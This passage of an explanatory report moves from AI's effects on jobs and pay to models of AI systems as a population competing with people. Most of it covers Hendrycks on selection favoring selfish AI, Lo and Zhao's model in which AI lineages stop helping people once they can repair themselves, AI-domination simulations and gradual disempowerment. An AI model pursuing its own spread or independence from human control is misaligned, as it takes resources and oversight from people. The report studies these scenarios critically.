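People were also predicted to move toward work that AI does less well, and beginners seem to be doing so. Before GitHub Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into jobs with a lot of coding, and *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* estimates that adoption cuts this to 52%. (The share would drop somewhat even if nobody moved, because firms hire fewer coders.) More young people are also becoming home health aides, and graduates with majors exposed to AI are moving to sectors that pay less. These workers are moving in the predicted direction, but usually into worse jobs.

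In the 41-country study, by contrast, senior employment shifted toward exposed occupations. Danish workers who took up chatbots also tended to move to higher-paying occupations where the tools are more useful. These shifts contradict the prediction as stated, but they make sense if AI complements these workers, who would then have reason to move to occupations where it is useful. The prediction should have covered only workers for whom AI is a substitute.

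Nobody has properly tested whether differences between people and AI protect workers less as AI gets cheaper. The gap for young workers widened from 15% to 19% in less than a year, while AI became cheaper for a given level of ability. But AI also became far more capable over that period, and either change could have widened the gap. Anthropic's 20% price cut in 2026 also came with a better model, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of price.

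Pay was expected to rise for human work that AI needs but can't do. There is little sign of this so far. Employers want more experienced workers, but base pay has grown at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed occupations. Among experienced people who changed jobs, starting pay grew slightly faster in exposed jobs, while pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs for people who stayed with their employer. Danish earnings haven't changed either. Employers may be slow to change salaries. Base pay also excludes bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of senior software engineers' earnings and would probably rise first if AI has made these engineers scarcer.

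## AI systems as a population that competes for resources

So far this report has used ecology as an analogy and treated AI as something companies buy and run. Some researchers take the comparison literally and think AI systems could become a population that spreads by natural selection and competes with people for energy, land and capital. People could then lose more than their jobs, because a species that loses such a competition can die out.

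In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines were evolving and gaining ground on people. He thought they would probably treat us kindly because they depended on us. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected artificial organisms to evolve extremely fast because they would partly control their own reproduction. An animal can't choose its offspring's genes, but a program could pass on improvements it had made to itself.

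### What would have to be true

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some kinds spread faster than others.

AI systems already meet all three conditions. Companies train models that differ, build new models from parts of old ones, and run more copies of those that sell. Web browsers meet the conditions too. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Since people don't expect browsers to compete with them for land, meeting the conditions isn't enough to show that AI systems will.

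To compete for resources as a population, AI systems would have to keep resources for themselves, influence how many copies of them exist, and survive without human help. Today companies own the systems, pay for the electricity and decide how many copies to run. Data centers use land and power that people could use for other things, but companies run them to serve paying customers. Companies also have little reason to build systems that pursue their own survival. Yang and Zhai describe such systems as risky and of limited economic use.

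However, human control over the selection may be weakening. In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post written with Anthropic's Claude, Bardi points out that developers increasingly train models on text from other models and let AI evaluate the results. Both practices leave people with less influence over which systems spread.

Hendrycks argues that selection will favor selfish AI, meaning systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent with fewer restrictions has more ways to make money for its company, so companies that use such agents can outcompete more careful ones. Even if some developers build AI that puts people first, he expects less scrupulous developers to win.

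This pressure is real, but the argument doesn't show how strong it is. Customers also select AI for its usefulness to them. Farmers have bred dairy cows to produce far more milk than their calves need. Similarly, as long as people decide which AI systems to copy, selection can favor systems that serve people, or at least the people who pay for them.

### Why helping people could pay

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model built to test Butler's idea that dependence would make machines kind. The model follows lineages, which are groups of AI copies that share a model or a training method. A copy can put all its resources into making more copies, or use some for a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned. The copies don't have to care about people or plan ahead, because the model only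 tracks which lineages multiply.

Helping people slows a lineage's growth. Suppose each copy normally leads to two copies in the next generation (one cycle of training and deployment), and helping reduces that number by 10%. A lineage whose copies all help then grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation instead of 2. Its help may make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but that benefits every lineage, including those that didn't help.

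Helping people can still benefit a lineage of AI agents, because its copies rely on the same software and data centers and one fault can disable them all. (Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single math problem in September 2026.) If people repair only the copies that helped them, a lineage with no helpful copies dies out the first time such a fault occurs.

In one of their examples, a failure happens in 5% of generations, and people repair every helpful copy and no others. The last column follows from their growth equation.

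| Share of copies that help | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 | Dies out |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 71% |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 78% |
| All | 1.80 | 1.00 | 75% |

The fastest-growing lineage is the one in which half the copies help. Its helpful copies work like insurance, which costs a little every year and pays out in a disaster.

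The insurance is worth less if people sometimes repair the wrong copies, or if AI can recover without them. In general,

best share of helpful copies = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a failure and c is how much a copy loses by helping. People repair a helpful copy with probability s, which must be above 50%, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. AI's capacity for repair is a fraction a of people's. If the result is negative, selection favors no help.

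Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations and helping costs 10%. At most 20% of copies will then help. If people choose correctly 95% of the time and AI has 5% of their repair capacity, the share drops to 9%. It drops to zero in either of two cases:

- AI has more than about 20% of people's repair capacity, however well people choose.
- People choose correctly less than about 86% of the time, even if AI can't repair itself at all.

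People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favors lineages in which every copy helps. With 95% accuracy and a 10% loss, a reward of just over 11% of a copy's normal output is enough. This is probably closest to the present situation, in which customers pay for useful AI. But they mostly pay for help to themselves, which can harm other people.

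### How the advantage could disappear

AI may get better at repairing itself. In the model, a lineage can put resources into its own backup systems instead of into helping people, and selection favors whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Once backups give more protection, selection shifts abruptly to favor lineages that don't help people at all.

Growth in the number of AI copies can make AI's own repair capacity more important, even without new technology. If people can do only a limited amount of repair, each copy gets less human help as the number of copies grows.

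People may also stop checking which systems deserve repair. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from it, including people who don't check. In the model, some people inherit a tendency to check, and they can die out because only they make the effort. If enough people check, AI becomes more helpful, and the benefit to those who check can outweigh their effort, but below a critical number of them, checking disappears. This is one of the less realistic parts of the model, since a government can tax everyone and pay a regulator to do the checking.

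This could take a long time. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop restricting which systems can multiply. In their three examples, the AI population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to its long-run behavior, or about 12 to 45 human generations if each spans 50 AI generations. During the first human generation, at least 87% of AI activity was still helpful on average, although the long-run share in one example was only 20%. AI could therefore seem reliably helpful for decades while selection slowly made it less so.

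### Enough help for people to survive

Even if selection preserves some helpfulness, it may not preserve enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow faster and unhelpful AI makes it shrink, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this increase, people survive in the long run only if

share of helpful copies > harm / (benefit + harm)

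where the benefit is what a helpful copy adds to human population growth and the harm is what an unhelpful one takes away. If the benefit is twice the harm, more than a third of copies have to help. In the example above, selection favors 9%. The human population would then die out alongside AI that still helped people some of the time, provided that AI could outgrow people without their repairs.

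In this model, AI can't drive people to extinction if it can't repair itself at all. As the human population shrinks, people can repair fewer AI systems, so failures reduce the AI population and the human population recovers. Butler's reasoning holds in this case, but only if AI never becomes able to maintain itself without people.

When AI can repair itself and a larger human population can do more repairs, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, the human population grew large enough within ten human generations to keep AI sufficiently helpful. Early failures gave people time by slowing the growth of AI.

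The model shows what could happen under its assumptions, but nobody has measured how likely those assumptions are to hold. Lo and Zhao say they have no data on how often such failures occur. They also assume the harm from unhelpful AI instead of deriving it from an economy in which people and AI bid for resources. Population growth is a doubtful measure of how people are doing, since birth rates are low in many rich countries. And if all copies of an AI model behave alike, a lineage can't reduce its risk by having only some copies help, so selection favors either full helpfulness or none.

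### Stability under governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also models people and AI as two interacting populations, but doesn't claim that AI is literally a species. In this model, people and AI benefit each other, while governance limits conflict between them. The model's two populations are certain to settle into a lasting balance if the forces that restrain growth and conflict are stronger than the boost people and AI give each other.

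Simulations with different amounts of governance gave these results:

| Governance | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance prevented domination by AI but also held AI back so much that people gained little from it. Chakraborty then varied how developed AI and governance were at the start. About 52% of the starting points led to coexistence. Another 40% led to domination by AI, mostly when AI was already highly developed. The rest got stuck in a state with few benefits.

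These percentages depend on which starting points Chakraborty chose to include, so they aren't probabilities. Governance reduces conflict in the simulations because the equations assume that it does. The simulations illustrate how too little and too much governance could both fail, but they don't provide evidence about how much is right.

Chakraborty's model shows whether a balance recovers after a disturbance, but it has no competing lineages, so it can't show whether natural selection would undermine that balance. Bees and flowers can have a stable relationship, yet a flower that produces no nectar saves energy and may still attract bees that expect some. If such flowers became common enough, the relationship could break down. The same could happen with AI systems if those that did less for people multiplied faster.

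### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose out even if AI systems never multiplied on their own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while companies need workers and customers who earn wages. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people.

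Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue. Governments with oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by AI companies might do the same. If AI also staffed the police and the army, there would be no human officers or soldiers to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

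Culture could change in a similar way. Beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, an idea that is disastrous for people could survive without them.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then rely entirely on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

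Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that could happen without AI deliberately seizing power. In the milder one, people stay comfortable or even get richer but have less and less influence. In the more extreme one, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

One objection is that ownership, votes and legal rights don't depend on being needed. Pensioners don't work, yet they keep their savings and their right to vote, and politicians listen to them carefully. Wealthy people who live on investments also keep their property. If people own AI systems that do what their owners want, they can use them to manage investments, follow politics and defend their rights in court. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual paths to human disempowerment still rely on AI being misaligned (pursuing goals people don't want), and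 that AI deliberately seeking power is a much greater danger.

This is a good reply to the claim that people would automatically lose their rights, but it is less reassuring about who would keep power. If a few people own most of the AI, they could stay in control while everyone else loses influence. Pensioners are also a special case, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and whom the state still needs. People who live only on investments or public payments can't earn back lost savings as workers can.

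Historical examples support both sides. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it, so formal power can outlast real power by centuries. But British kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its workers. No country has yet kept its institutions responsive to people whose work it didn't need at all.

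*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while governments still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. But AI can weaken that power without replacing everyone, because a strike achieves less once AI can keep the most important services running.

### Energy, land and space

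Bardi considers what would happen if AI systems competed directly with people for resources. AI needs electricity and people need food, and both can come from sunlight falling on land. In the extreme case, solar panels would cover the whole planet and leave no room for farms or forests.

Bardi thinks AI systems and people could occupy separate areas, as trees and grass do on a mountain. Trees shade out grass lower down, but higher up it is too cold for trees, so the grass gets full light. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people, including rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north.

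Most AI systems might eventually leave Earth. In orbit, a solar panel gets about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square meter with no nights or clouds, roughly seven times the average at the best sites on the ground. AI systems in space would still need minerals, protection from radiation and a way to shed heat, but Bardi thinks they could solve these problems and would then have little use for Earth's surface.

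The cost of energy in orbit depends on launching, cooling and replacing the equipment as well as on the amount of sunlight. Even if space were better for most purposes, AI systems or their owners would still have reason to put solar panels on farmland as long as the electricity was worth more than the crops. Space would protect farmland only if energy there became cheap enough to make those panels unprofitable.

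Bardi's other examples are less comforting than the mountain. Chimpanzees are now endangered, partly because people cleared forest for timber and land, although Bardi says they survived because they never competed directly with people, who had no interest in living in trees. He predicts a smaller human population that relies partly on metal recycled from the ruins of our cities.
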